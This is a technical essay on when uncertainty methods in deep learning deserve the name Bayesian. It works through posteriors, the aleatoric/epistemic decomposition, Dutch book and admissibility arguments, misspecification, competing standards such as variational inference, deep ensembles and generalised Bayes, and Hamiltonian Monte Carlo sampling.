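# When uncertainty methods in deep learning deserve to be called Bayesian

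## What Bayesian inference is and what its name promises

Bayesian inference is a way of learning from data that produces a probability distribution over possible explanations rather than a single best one. The analyst chooses a distribution before seeing the data, then reweights it by how well each explanation fits the data. Bayesian deep learning aims to do this with neural networks, and the label covers several kinds of methods. Some draw samples from the distribution that Bayes' rule defines, and some approximate it with a distribution that is easier to work with. Others, like dropout (switching parts of a network off at random) or averaging the predictions of several separately trained copies, have uses unrelated to Bayes, and researchers added the Bayesian interpretation. Whether a method deserves the label depends on what the label implies, which is fairly specific.

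A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, written $w$. It turns an input $x$, say an image, into an output, often a probability for each possible answer $y$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the examples in a data set $D$. The usual losses have a probabilistic meaning, which Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, spells out. Minimising squared error is the same as maximising the probability of the data under Gaussian noise. Minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is the same as maximising the probability of the correct labels. A penalty on large weights acts as a prior, so ordinary training looks for

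$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \left[\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)\right].$$

Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori estimate, or MAP. Its formula includes both the prior and the likelihood, but Wilson still describes the procedure as "not at all Bayesian" because it uses only one setting of the weights. A large network usually has many settings that fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions on new inputs. Training keeps one of them and doesn't record how much their predictions differ. The network's output probabilities don't measure that difference either. If a trained classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, that figure assumes one setting of the weights, and another setting with the same training loss might give 0.2.

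### From prior to prediction

The Bayesian alternative keeps all the settings and weights them. The prior $p(w)$ is a probability distribution over weights, fixed before the data are seen. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the observed data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

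A prediction for a new input then averages over every setting, each with its posterior weight:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

This average is the posterior predictive, and a Bayesian neural network is a network that predicts this way, using the posterior or an approximation of it. (In practice always an approximation, since nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a network with millions of weights.)

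An example with one unknown number shows all of this without any approximation. Write $N(m, v)$ for the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Let the unknown number $\theta$ have prior $N(0,1)$, let each reading equal $\theta$ plus noise of variance 1, and suppose that every reading happens to come out as exactly 1. After $n$ readings the logarithm of prior times likelihood is, up to a constant,

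$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 - \tfrac{n}{2}(1-\theta)^2,$$

a parabola in $\theta$ with its peak at $n/(n+1)$ and curvature $n+1$. So the posterior is $N\!\left(\tfrac{n}{n+1}, \tfrac{1}{n+1}\right)$: $N(0.5, 0.5)$ after one reading, $N(0.9, 0.1)$ after nine and $N(0.99, 0.01)$ after ninety-nine. The general rule is that precisions, the inverses of variances, add up. The prior contributes 1 and each reading contributes 1.

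Ordinary training on the same problem maximises the same expression and returns 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which are the centres of the posteriors without their widths. After one observation, the posterior predictive for the next reading is $N(0.5, 1.5)$. Plugging in the trained value instead gives $N(0.5, 1)$, which is too narrow because it treats 0.5 as the known true value.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

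The variance of 1.5 has two parts. One unit is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the noise and would remain even if $\theta$ were known. The other 0.5 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing $\theta$ and would shrink with more readings. This split is an instance of the law of total variance, by which the variance of an outcome equals the average of its variance given the parameters plus the variance of its mean given the parameters.

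Variance suits numerical outcomes. For class labels, and for predictive distributions with several peaks, the usual tool is entropy, written $H$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied the decomposition to Bayesian neural networks, and it has since become standard:

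$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\,H[p(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about $y$ from learning $w$. A normal distribution with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e v)$, so in the example the mutual information is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of total variance to noise variance. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

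| Readings so far | Posterior for $\theta$ | Variance of next reading | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $N(0, 1)$ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.347 |
| 1 | $N(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.203 |
| 9 | $N(0.9, 0.1)$ | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.048 |
| 99 | $N(0.99, 0.01)$ | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another knows that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of one half, so both have a total entropy of 1 bit. The first person's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, so no number of tosses will reduce it, while the second person's is entirely epistemic and disappears after one toss. A method that outputs only the probability of heads cannot distinguish these cases. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as a "fundamentally Bayesian object" because it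 cannot be computed without a distribution over the parameters.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists objections raised in 2023 to using mutual information as the measure, including that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, if every coin bias between 0 and 1 is equally probable, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. This is well below the 1 bit for the coin with two identical sides, although a flat distribution over biases looks like the more ignorant state. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) replies that the measure follows from the choice of loss, and questions whether the flat distribution should score higher at all. The reply seems right for prediction, because learning the bias of the coin with identical sides removes every future error, while learning a bias of 0.6 leaves most of them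 in place. Measuring ignorance about the bias itself requires a different quantity.

A more practical worry is that the identity holds for any distribution over weights, including a bad one. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which estimated epistemic uncertainty became small as networks grew, even with little training data.

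### What follows from using Bayes' rule

A posterior narrows as relevant data accumulate. In the example the variance is $1/(n+1)$, so four times the data roughly halves the width. In other models a surprising observation can widen the posterior, but the expected posterior variance never exceeds the current one. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior for large samples, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, state it for smooth models with a finite number of parameters. If one parameter value generated the data, the data can distinguish it from the others, and the prior has positive mass around it, then the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with a variance that shrinks like $1/n$. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, then also contains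 the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments.

Neural networks fit these conditions badly. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights without changing the function, so the data cannot identify one true setting of the weights. At most, we can reasonably expect the predictions to concentrate, and only at inputs where the data are informative.

Bayes' rule also gives the same answer whether data arrive together or one at a time. Provided that the observations are independent given the parameters,

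$$p(w \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid w)\,p(D_1 \mid w)\,p(w),$$

and the order of the factors makes no difference. Take the posterior after one reading, $N(0.5, 0.5)$, use it as a prior, and add eight more readings of 1. The precision is $2 + 8 = 10$ and the mean is $(2 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 1)/10 = 0.9$, exactly as before. A related property is that beliefs have no foreseeable drift. After one reading the expected value of the next is 0.5, and a reading of 0.5 would leave the posterior mean at 0.5. Anyone who could predict which way the estimate was about to move should have moved it already.

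Philosophers usually defend coherence with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the simplest case. A person believes a claim to degree 0.75 and its negation to degree 0.30. This person would consider \$75 a fair price for a bet that pays \$100 if the claim is true, and \$30 a fair price for one that pays \$100 if it is false. Buying both costs \$105 and returns \$100 whatever happens. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that no Dutch book can be made against beliefs that obey the probability axioms.

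David Lewis devised a second version of the argument, which covers learning. Suppose someone gives evidence $E$ a probability of 0.5 and gives $A$ a probability of 0.8 if $E$ is true, but plans to believe $A$ only to degree 0.6 after learning $E$. A bookmaker sells this person three bets at prices the person considers fair: \$40 for a bet that pays \$100 if both $A$ and $E$ hold, \$40 for one that pays \$80 if $E$ fails, and \$10 for one that pays \$20 if $E$ holds. The bets cost \$90 in total. If $E$ fails, the person collects \$80. If $E$ holds, the person collects \$20 and sells the first bet back for \$60, which the person now considers its fair price. The person therefore receives \$80 and loses \$10 in either case. Following Bayes' rule, which here means believing $A$ to degree 0.8 after learning $E$, prevents this sure loss.

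How much this proves is debatable. People can decline to bet, and an incoherent person might just as well meet a bookmaker whose bets guarantee them a gain. The learning version works only against someone with a fixed plan to depart from the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adopts a modest reading, in which the sure loss reveals a defect in how the person evaluates options, given some idealising assumptions about how belief connects to betting. The learning version matters more for neural networks. A classifier whose outputs are positive and sum to one already passes the test at any single moment, whether it is trained well or badly, but ordinary training lacks a rule that connects its probabilities before new data to its probabilities after. Coherence also does not select a prior. Some coherent priors make the next raven *less* likely to be black after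 a hundred black ravens have been seen.

### Admissible decisions

The remaining promise concerns decisions. The risk of a decision rule is its expected loss for a given true parameter. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is sometimes lower across the possible parameter values, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer brought a classical result about admissibility into deep learning in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stating it in its bluntest form: "the only admissible decision rules are Bayesian".

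With finitely many parameter values and finite losses, every admissible rule is optimal under some prior. Each rule corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its risks under the different parameter values. The set of these points is convex because randomising between rules fills in the space between them. The admissible rules lie on the set's lower edge, and a flat surface passes through each point of that edge with the whole set on one side. The surface's coefficients are non-negative, and rescaling them to sum to one gives a prior under which the rule is optimal. Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every parameter value positive probability. A rule that dominated it would have a lower average risk under that prior, which contradicts the Bayes rule's optimality.

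Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, show that a natural way to predict a coin toss fails this test. The method uses the frequency of heads so far as the probability that the next toss is heads. After three heads in three tosses, it gives tails a probability of zero, so a tail on the next toss would incur infinite logarithmic loss. The Bayesian prediction under the Jeffreys prior gives heads a probability of $(3 + \tfrac12)/(3+1) = 0.875$, and this rule has lower risk for every true bias strictly between 0 and 1. The frequency rule also has the no-drift property under its own predictions, so self-consistency alone does not guarantee admissibility.

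Beyond the finite case, the slogan holds only under certain conditions. Abraham Wald's complete class theorems from the mid-twentieth century assume a compact parameter space (closed and bounded, for ordinary numbers) and strong continuity of losses or likelihoods. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) notes that the running example, estimating a normal mean under squared error, already falls outside these conditions. With one reading $y$, the estimate $y$ has risk 1 whatever $\theta$ is. The posterior mean $y/2$ has risk $(1+\theta^2)/4$, which is lower when $\theta$ is within about 1.73 of zero and higher beyond, so neither estimate dominates the other. The estimate $y$ is admissible, but no prior in the strict sense produces it. It is a limit of Bayes rules under ever wider priors. Charles Stein showed that with three or more unknown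 means, the same limit is inadmissible. Network weights range over an unbounded space of very many dimensions, so the theorem does not automatically carry over to them.

Admissibility is also a weak requirement. In the running example, the rule "always answer 3" is admissible because no other rule has zero risk when $\theta$ is 3.

### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

None of these properties guarantees calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration holds on average if the parameter is drawn from the prior and the data from the likelihood. Otherwise it may fail, and a wrong prior has different consequences from a wrong likelihood.

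After one reading, the 95% credible interval is $y/2 \pm 1.39$. If the true $\theta$ is 3, which the prior $N(0,1)$ makes very improbable, this interval contains $\theta$ in only about 41% of repeated experiments. After ninety-nine readings, coverage rises to about 94% because the data outweigh the prior. This is the usual reason given for not worrying about the prior, and it is a good one in simple models.

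More data does not remove the error caused by a wrong likelihood. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider this same model with the noise variance fixed at 1 when the real variance is different. If the real variance is 9, the error in the average reading is typically three times what the model assumes, and a 95% interval around the average covers the truth about 49% of the time, whether there are a thousand readings or a million. Coverage falls towards zero as the real variance grows and rises towards 100% as it shrinks. The problem is already visible in the running example. Ninety-nine readings of exactly 1 would be extremely unlikely if the noise had variance 1, yet the posterior variance is still 0.01, because the formula depends on the number of readings and not on their scatter.

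A model is misspecified when no parameter value describes the process that produced the data. In regular models, the posterior then still concentrates at the parameter whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. So epistemic uncertainty, as the model measures it, can go to zero even though the model is wrong. Bochkina (2022) explains in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that, under misspecification, the posterior variance generally differs from the variance that valid intervals would need. Wilson also notes that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is correct, so predictions may get worse with more data if the truth is a combination of several settings.

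### Why the derivation matters for safety

How an uncertainty estimate was derived matters less on familiar inputs, where an engineer can compare stated probabilities with outcomes on held-out labelled examples and correct them if they are off. But safety measures need estimates for inputs unlike anything in the training data and for failures too rare to appear in a test set. A system might use these estimates to decide whether to ask a human or hold back from an action, yet no labels exist to check them. Conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets with guaranteed coverage and needs no prior, has the same problem, because its guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones. Engineers then have to judge an estimate by how it was derived, and calling it "Bayesian" is a claim about that derivation.

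Now suppose $\theta$ is the slope of a line, so that $y = \theta x$ plus noise, and all the readings of 1 come from $x = 1$. The posteriors are the same as before. At $x = 10$, where there are no readings, the predictive variance is 1 plus 100 times the posterior variance: 51 after one reading and 2 after ninety-nine. Using a single trained value of $\theta$ would give a variance of 1 in both cases. The larger Bayesian variance is a useful warning that the slope is poorly known, and calculating it requires no labels at $x = 10$.

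But suppose the real relation is $y = x^2$. Readings at $x = 1$ cannot distinguish it from a line. After ninety-nine of them, the prediction at $x = 10$ is 9.9 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, but the true value is 100. The computation is exact, and every promise about coherence and updating holds. The prior gave curves zero probability, so no amount of data at $x = 1$ could have revealed the error. A neural network's estimate can also go wrong because its posterior is only approximate. Researchers disagree about what such an approximation has to preserve.

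## Rival standards for calling an approximation Bayesian

Researchers still apply opposite labels to the same method. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of one network, each trained from a different random start. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) calls this a "non-Bayesian method". A month later, *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) described it as an approximation of the posterior. The right label depends on what an approximation must share with the exact answer. All inference in large networks is approximate, so this question arises for every method. Researchers have proposed four standards: derivation from Bayes' rule, closeness to the exact prediction, correct behaviour on problems with known answers, and a broader version of Bayes' rule.

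### Derivation from a stated prior and likelihood

The most traditional standard looks at where a method comes from. Its designer writes down a prior and a likelihood, which together determine a posterior, and then derives a procedure that reduces a defined distance to that posterior. Variational inference, which picks the closest member of a simple family of distributions, is the usual example. It may seem impossible to reduce the distance to something nobody can compute, but an identity gets around this. For any distribution $q$ over the weights,

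$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(D \mid w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w)) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)) - \log p(D),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term does not depend on $q$. So minimising the left side, which needs only the prior and the likelihood, also minimises the distance to the posterior. If $q$ can be any distribution at all, the minimum is the posterior itself. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, conclude that standard variational inference gives the best answer within its family, as judged by the objective that Bayes' rule solves exactly.

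This standard is appealing because users know what a method is meant to approximate and what compromises the approximation involves. This knowledge matters most on unfamiliar inputs.

A method can minimise its distance to the posterior and still end up far from it. Suppose the family contains only normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.001. In the running example (prior $N(0,1)$, noise variance 1, one reading of 1), the closest member to the posterior $N(0.5, 0.5)$ is $N(0.5, 0.000001)$. The derivation is correct, but the result is ordinary training plus an error bar that would be just as wide after ninety-nine readings. Families used in practice are less extreme, but Knoblauch and colleagues think that many results in common use "barely deserve to be called approximations". Their example is the family that treats the weights as independent, although the weights of a trained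 network depend heavily on one another.

A derivation can also be exact because of the model its author chose. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, proposes a distribution over weights with variance 1 along directions that, near the trained weights, leave the network's outputs on the training data unchanged, and variance 0 along the others. The thesis presents this as an exact posterior, in contrast to "unprincipled" approximations, and concedes that the Bayesian assumptions behind it are extreme. A linear model with a standard normal prior and no noise has a posterior of this form. If the data show that two weights add up to exactly 1, their sum has posterior variance 0, while their difference keeps its prior variance of 2.

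Some disputes are about whether the derivation holds at all. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) examined dropout at test time, which its users usually justify as variational inference. They argue that the method changes the model, and that on problems with a known exact answer its predictive distribution gives the true model zero probability.

### Closeness to the exact prediction

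Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, judge an approximation by its predictions rather than by how it was derived. They argue that the posterior is useful because averaging the model's predictions over it gives the posterior predictive, so an approximation has to be accurate only where it affects that average. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, apply this reasoning to the label "Bayesian". Every method in deep learning departs from exact inference somewhere and so is "non-Bayesian" in some respect. They conclude that sorting methods into two classes is ill-posed, and that it makes more sense to place them on a spectrum by how closely they match the exact posterior predictive.

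They also point out that the usual grounds for excluding a method would exclude accepted ones too. For example, if a Bayesian method had to converge to the exact answer as it draws more samples, a Gaussian approximation to a posterior with several peaks would not qualify, because more samples only reproduce the Gaussian more precisely.

An engineer can usually afford to evaluate somewhere between ten and a hundred settings of the weights, and under that constraint faithful samples are not obviously what one wants. Say that half the posterior probability lies in a region where the networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9, and half in a region where they give it 0.1. The exact prediction is 0.5. Ten samples from the first region give 0.9. One network from each region gives 0.5, although two points are a hopeless picture of the posterior. (In their own small regression problem, a deep ensemble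 came closer to a long sampling run than a variational approximation did.)

This seems to me a convincing case against deciding whether a method is Bayesian by its origins. If a method with no Bayesian motivation succeeds because it comes close to the Bayesian prediction, its success is hardly evidence against Bayesian inference. But closeness is hard to measure. Measuring it requires a reference posterior, which nobody has for the largest networks, and closeness on some test inputs doesn't establish closeness on others. Closeness is also different from accuracy. Wilson and Izmailov note that ensembles can outperform exact averaging when test data differ somewhat from training data.

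Comparing predictions one case at a time has another problem. As with the two coins earlier, a single probability of one half does not show whether more data would help. Joint predictions, which give probabilities for several outcomes together, do show this. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses the example of a network that gives a probability of one half that a random person will see a drawing as a rabbit rather than a duck. If people disagree, the joint probability that two viewers both say "rabbit" should be about a quarter. If everyone sees the same thing and the network doesn't know which, it should be one half.

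The error can be large. After one reading in the running example, the exact prediction for the next reading is $N(0.5, 1.5)$. A method could report the same distribution but treat all of the variance as noise. It would match the exact answer on single predictions, but it would give a variance of 0.015 for the average of the next hundred readings. The exact variance is 0.51, because the error in $\theta$ is common to all hundred readings and does not average out. Wilson and Izmailov's spectrum can account for this difference if closeness includes joint predictions as well.

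### Correct behaviour where the answer is known

Osband and colleagues study agents that learn by trial and error. They want an agent whose uncertainty reflects what it has not yet tried, and they are openly indifferent to whether the method is philosophically Bayesian. They check for this with tests that need no reference posterior. One test is whether the method is exact when the model is linear and all the distributions are Gaussian, since the right answer then has a closed form.

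Their own recipe passes this test. It draws one sample by adding fresh noise to each reading, drawing a random value from the prior, and finding the $\theta$ that minimises the total squared distance to the noisy readings and the prior draw. (With unequal variances, the terms need weights.) With a single reading of 1, the noisy copy $\tilde{y}$ has distribution $N(1,1)$ and the prior draw $\tilde\theta$ has distribution $N(0,1)$. The minimiser is $(\tilde{y} + \tilde\theta)/2$, with mean 0.5 and variance $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$, which matches the posterior exactly. With nine readings, the minimiser is the average of nine noisy copies and one prior draw, and its distribution, $N(0.9, 0.1)$, is also the exact posterior. Every step is ordinary training on perturbed data, so an engineer can run the same recipe with a neural network, though the samples are then no longer exact.

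They also expect the estimate to concentrate as data accumulate. If a coin comes up heads and tails equally often, a posterior for its bias that starts from a flat prior has a standard deviation of about 0.10 after twenty tosses and 0.035 after two hundred. A method that learns the distribution of outcomes gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, however many tosses there are. Both methods produce a distribution, but only the posterior shows how much the agent has left to learn. The family with the fixed standard deviation of 0.001 fails both tests, even though its derivation is correct.

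These tests are easy to run and catch real failures, but passing them proves little. A method could pass by using the exact formula for linear models and, for everything else, reporting a narrowing distribution around an arbitrary number. Osband and colleagues themselves call the tests "sanity checks" and say that passing them guarantees nothing about harder problems. Even under exact inference, a posterior can concentrate on a wrong answer, as in the earlier example of a line fitted to a curve.

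### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

The remaining standard changes the definition of Bayesian updating so that it no longer requires a complete probability model of the data. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) point out that such a model is usually wrong and often describes more than the analyst cares about. Someone who wants to know a median shouldn't have to model the whole distribution. They instead connect the parameter to the data through a loss $\ell(\theta, x)$, such as $|\theta - x|$ for a median, and treat the choice of a new belief distribution as a decision. The analyst picks the distribution that minimises its expected loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior.

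They then require that the result be the same whether data arrive together or one at a time. This requirement, they prove, forces the penalty to be the KL divergence, and the solution is

$$q(\theta) \propto \exp\{-w\,\ell(\theta, x)\}\;p(\theta),$$

with a positive weight $w$. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $w = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. Otherwise it is a generalised posterior, and they insist that it is a valid update in its own right and not an approximation to anything.

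The weak point is the choice of the weight $w$. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ and ninety-nine readings of 1, the generalised posterior is $N(0.99, 0.01)$ for $w = 1$, but about $N(0.92, 0.083)$ for $w = 1/9$ and $N(0.999, 0.001)$ for $w = 10$. The value 1/9 is right if the real noise variance is 9, so choosing $w$ well can correct the overconfidence that a wrong likelihood causes. But the loss alone does not determine which value is right. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) explains that a general Bayesian must be willing to bet at the posterior's odds, so the loss needs a scale that makes those odds meaningful.

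Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set the weight without recommending one over the others. The problem is still open, and new methods continue to appear, including those in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) and *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026). The latter notes that existing methods have different objectives. For example, some score sequential predictions, while others estimate how often credible regions would cover the truth in resampled data.

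Knoblauch and colleagues also let the analyst replace the divergence. They define a posterior by a loss, a divergence from the prior, and a set of permitted distributions. Exact Bayes and standard variational inference are both special cases. They want other divergences because the priors in Bayesian neural networks rarely represent anyone's beliefs. The default prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution, which implies a single most probable network and no dependence between layers. Researchers know that both implications are false. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still describes the prior as under-examined. When the prior is bad, a divergence that penalizes departures from it less severely may give better results.

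The scheme of Knoblauch and colleagues does not guarantee the property that Bissiri and colleagues started from, that updating on observations one at a time gives the same answer as updating on them together. Suppose we reverse the arguments of the KL divergence and restrict the answer to normal distributions. Starting from $N(0,1)$ with two readings of 1 and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$, updating on one reading and then the other gives about $N(0.60, 0.49)$, while updating on both together gives about $N(0.54, 0.59)$. Knoblauch and colleagues accept this because they consider the property desirable only if the prior is right and computing power is unlimited, and they built the scheme for cases where neither is true.

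Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, object to the whole optimisation view. They argue that a distribution that minimises expected loss near a prior is a weighted collection of models, and that nothing in the minimisation makes its spread a measure of uncertainty. They would judge a prior by whether the resulting 95% prediction intervals contain 95% of new outcomes across many training sets. This test is reasonable for familiar inputs but doesn't help much where outcomes are missing.

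### Choosing the prior after the fact

So far the prior has been something that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. If we drop that condition, the label loses most of its content. Suppose someone sees one observation of 1, with noise variance 1, and reports $N(3, 0.25)$ for $\theta$. Under the prior $N(0,1)$ this is badly wrong. But we can divide the report by the likelihood and call the result a prior:

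$$\tilde{p}(\theta) \propto \frac{q(\theta)}{p(D \mid \theta)}.$$

Subtracting the precisions gives a new prior with precision $4 - 1 = 3$ and mean $(4 \times 3 - 1 \times 1)/3 = 11/3$. The report is therefore the exact posterior for the prior $N(11/3, 1/3)$.

Almost any report qualifies as an exact posterior this way. The exceptions are reports for which the quotient has an infinite integral and so cannot be normalised into a prior. In this example, those include normal reports with variance 1 or more. Even a single trained value qualifies, as the posterior from a prior that puts all its probability on that value. Generalised Bayes adds further freedom, because even with the prior fixed at $N(0,1)$, the loss $\log p(\theta) - \log q(\theta)$ makes the same report an exact generalised posterior. The prior, the loss and the loss's weight therefore all need to be fixed in advance. Otherwise,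 requiring a derivation excludes almost nothing, and there is no fixed posterior to measure closeness against.

A prior fixed in advance can predict the data badly. The prior $N(11/3, 1/3)$ predicts the first reading with the distribution $N(3.67, 1.33)$, which gives the actual reading of 1 about a ninth of the density that the prior $N(0,1)$ gives it. Someone who had announced this prior beforehand would have lost credibility. The prior also determines what must be reported for other data. If the reading had been −1, the report would have had to be $N(2.5, 0.25)$. If a second reading of 1 arrives, the report must become $N(2.6, 0.2)$. A method that repeats $N(3, 0.25)$ after the second reading would need a different prior, $N(5, 0.5)$, so no single prior produces both of its reports. The guarantees about updating and sure losses all concern a method's reports across possible data, so one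 report can't show whether a method has them.

The prior must not depend on the data, but it can be identified after the method is already in use. A mathematician might discover years later that a popular method equals exact inference under some prior, and the discovery is real if the same prior works for every data set.

### Learning the prior from the same data

Empirical Bayes lets the prior depend partly on the data. The analyst chooses a family of priors, uses the data to select one member, usually the one that makes the observed data most probable, and then applies Bayes' rule to the same data as if that prior had been fixed in advance. Bissiri and colleagues mention the usual assumption that the data are separate from the information that produced the prior. Empirical Bayes violates this assumption, and how much harm this does depends on how much of the prior is chosen using the data.

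One method uses a prior from the family $N(0, \tau^2)$ and chooses $\tau^2$ to fit the readings. After a single reading of 1, the best-fitting value is $\tau^2 = 0$, so the posterior puts all its probability on $\theta = 0$. After nine readings of 1, the best-fitting value is $\tau^2 = 0.89$ and the posterior is about $N(0.89, 0.099)$, very close to the $N(0.9, 0.1)$ that the fixed prior gives. If a thousand unknown quantities share one $\tau^2$, each reading has only a small influence on the prior it is combined with, and using the data twice hardly matters.

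At the other extreme, the analyst might choose any prior that best fits the data. After one reading of 1, that prior puts all its probability on $\theta = 1$, which reproduces maximum likelihood and leaves no uncertainty. A theorem that presents deep ensembles as empirical Bayes depends on letting the prior be very flexible in this way. I would call empirical Bayes close to fully Bayesian when the analyst uses the data to estimate a few numbers that many parameters share, and Bayesian in little more than form when the analyst can use the data to choose the whole prior.

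### Questions to ask of a method

The standards are more compatible than their advocates sometimes suggest. Derivation identifies what a method is meant to approximate, and closeness measures how far the result is from that target, but both need a prior that doesn't depend on the data. Closeness is hardest to measure on unfamiliar inputs, so judgements there have to rely more on derivation and behaviour on known problems. The following questions apply these standards to a particular method.

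- What are the prior and the likelihood, and did the data help to choose either?
- What distance to the posterior does the method reduce, and how much of it remains?
- How close are its predictions to those of a reference posterior, including joint predictions for several cases?
- Is it exact for a linear model with Gaussian distributions?
- Does its uncertainty shrink when relevant data arrive, and stay put when they don't?
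- If it uses another loss or divergence, who set the weight, and does updating in steps still agree with updating all at once?

A few methods output predictions without any distribution over weights. For those methods, the questions about priors and joint predictions apply to the predictions themselves.

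## Sampling a neural network's posterior directly

The best available reference posterior for a neural network comes from sampling. A sampler draws many weight settings, with each region of weight space represented roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Drawing these samples is the hard part, and averaging the predictions of the sampled networks then approximates the posterior predictive.

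### From random steps to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the integral in Bayes' rule by using only ratios of probabilities. It builds a chain of weight settings, each reached from the one before by a partly random step. The steps depend on an energy,

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

which is the ordinary training loss summed over the data, plus the penalty that comes from the prior. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(w)}$, so low energy means high probability. In the running example (prior $N(0,1)$, noise variance 1, one reading of 1) the energy is $(\theta - 0.5)^2$ plus a constant.

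The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, proposes a random nearby value. If the energy there is lower, the chain moves. If it is higher by $\Delta U$, the chain moves with probability $e^{-\Delta U}$ and otherwise stays, adding the current value to the list again. A proposal to go from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the energy by 1, so the chain accepts it with probability 0.37. To see why this rule gives the right proportions, suppose that A is three times as probable as B. The chain accepts every proposed move from B to A but only a third of those from A to B. Once it spends three times as long at A as at B, it moves equally often in each direction, so the proportions stop changing.

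This works badly in a large network. A random change to hundreds of thousands of weights almost always raises the loss, so the steps have to be tiny. A random walk also needs about 10,000 steps to get 100 step lengths from its starting point. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the loss to travel further. It treats the weights as the position of a particle rolling over the energy surface, and produces each new sample as follows.

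1. Draw a random momentum $m$ from a standard normal distribution, one number per weight.
2. Follow the particle for a fixed time in small "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each step changes $m$ by $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$, moves $w$ by $\varepsilon m$, and then changes $m$ by $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$ again at the new position.
3. Compute the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac12 \lVert m \rVert^2$ at both ends. Accept the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, or else repeat the old weights on the list.

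In the running example, starting from $\theta = 0.5$ and $m = 1$ with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first leapfrog step gives $\theta = 1$ and $m = 0.75$, and the second gives $\theta = 1.25$ and $m = 0.125$. The total energy, without the constant, rises from 0.5 to 0.570, so HMC accepts the move with probability 0.93. The Metropolis rule would accept a jump straight from 0.5 to 1.25 with probability 0.57. Exact motion conserves total energy, so HMC rejects moves only because of the error from finite steps.

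Sampling comes closest to exact inference in a neural network because it assumes nothing about the posterior's shape and its error shrinks as the chain runs longer. Running variational inference longer doesn't remove the error caused by its choice of approximating family. But sampling is guaranteed to converge to the posterior only as the chain's length goes to infinity, and nobody knows in advance how long the chain needs to be in practice.

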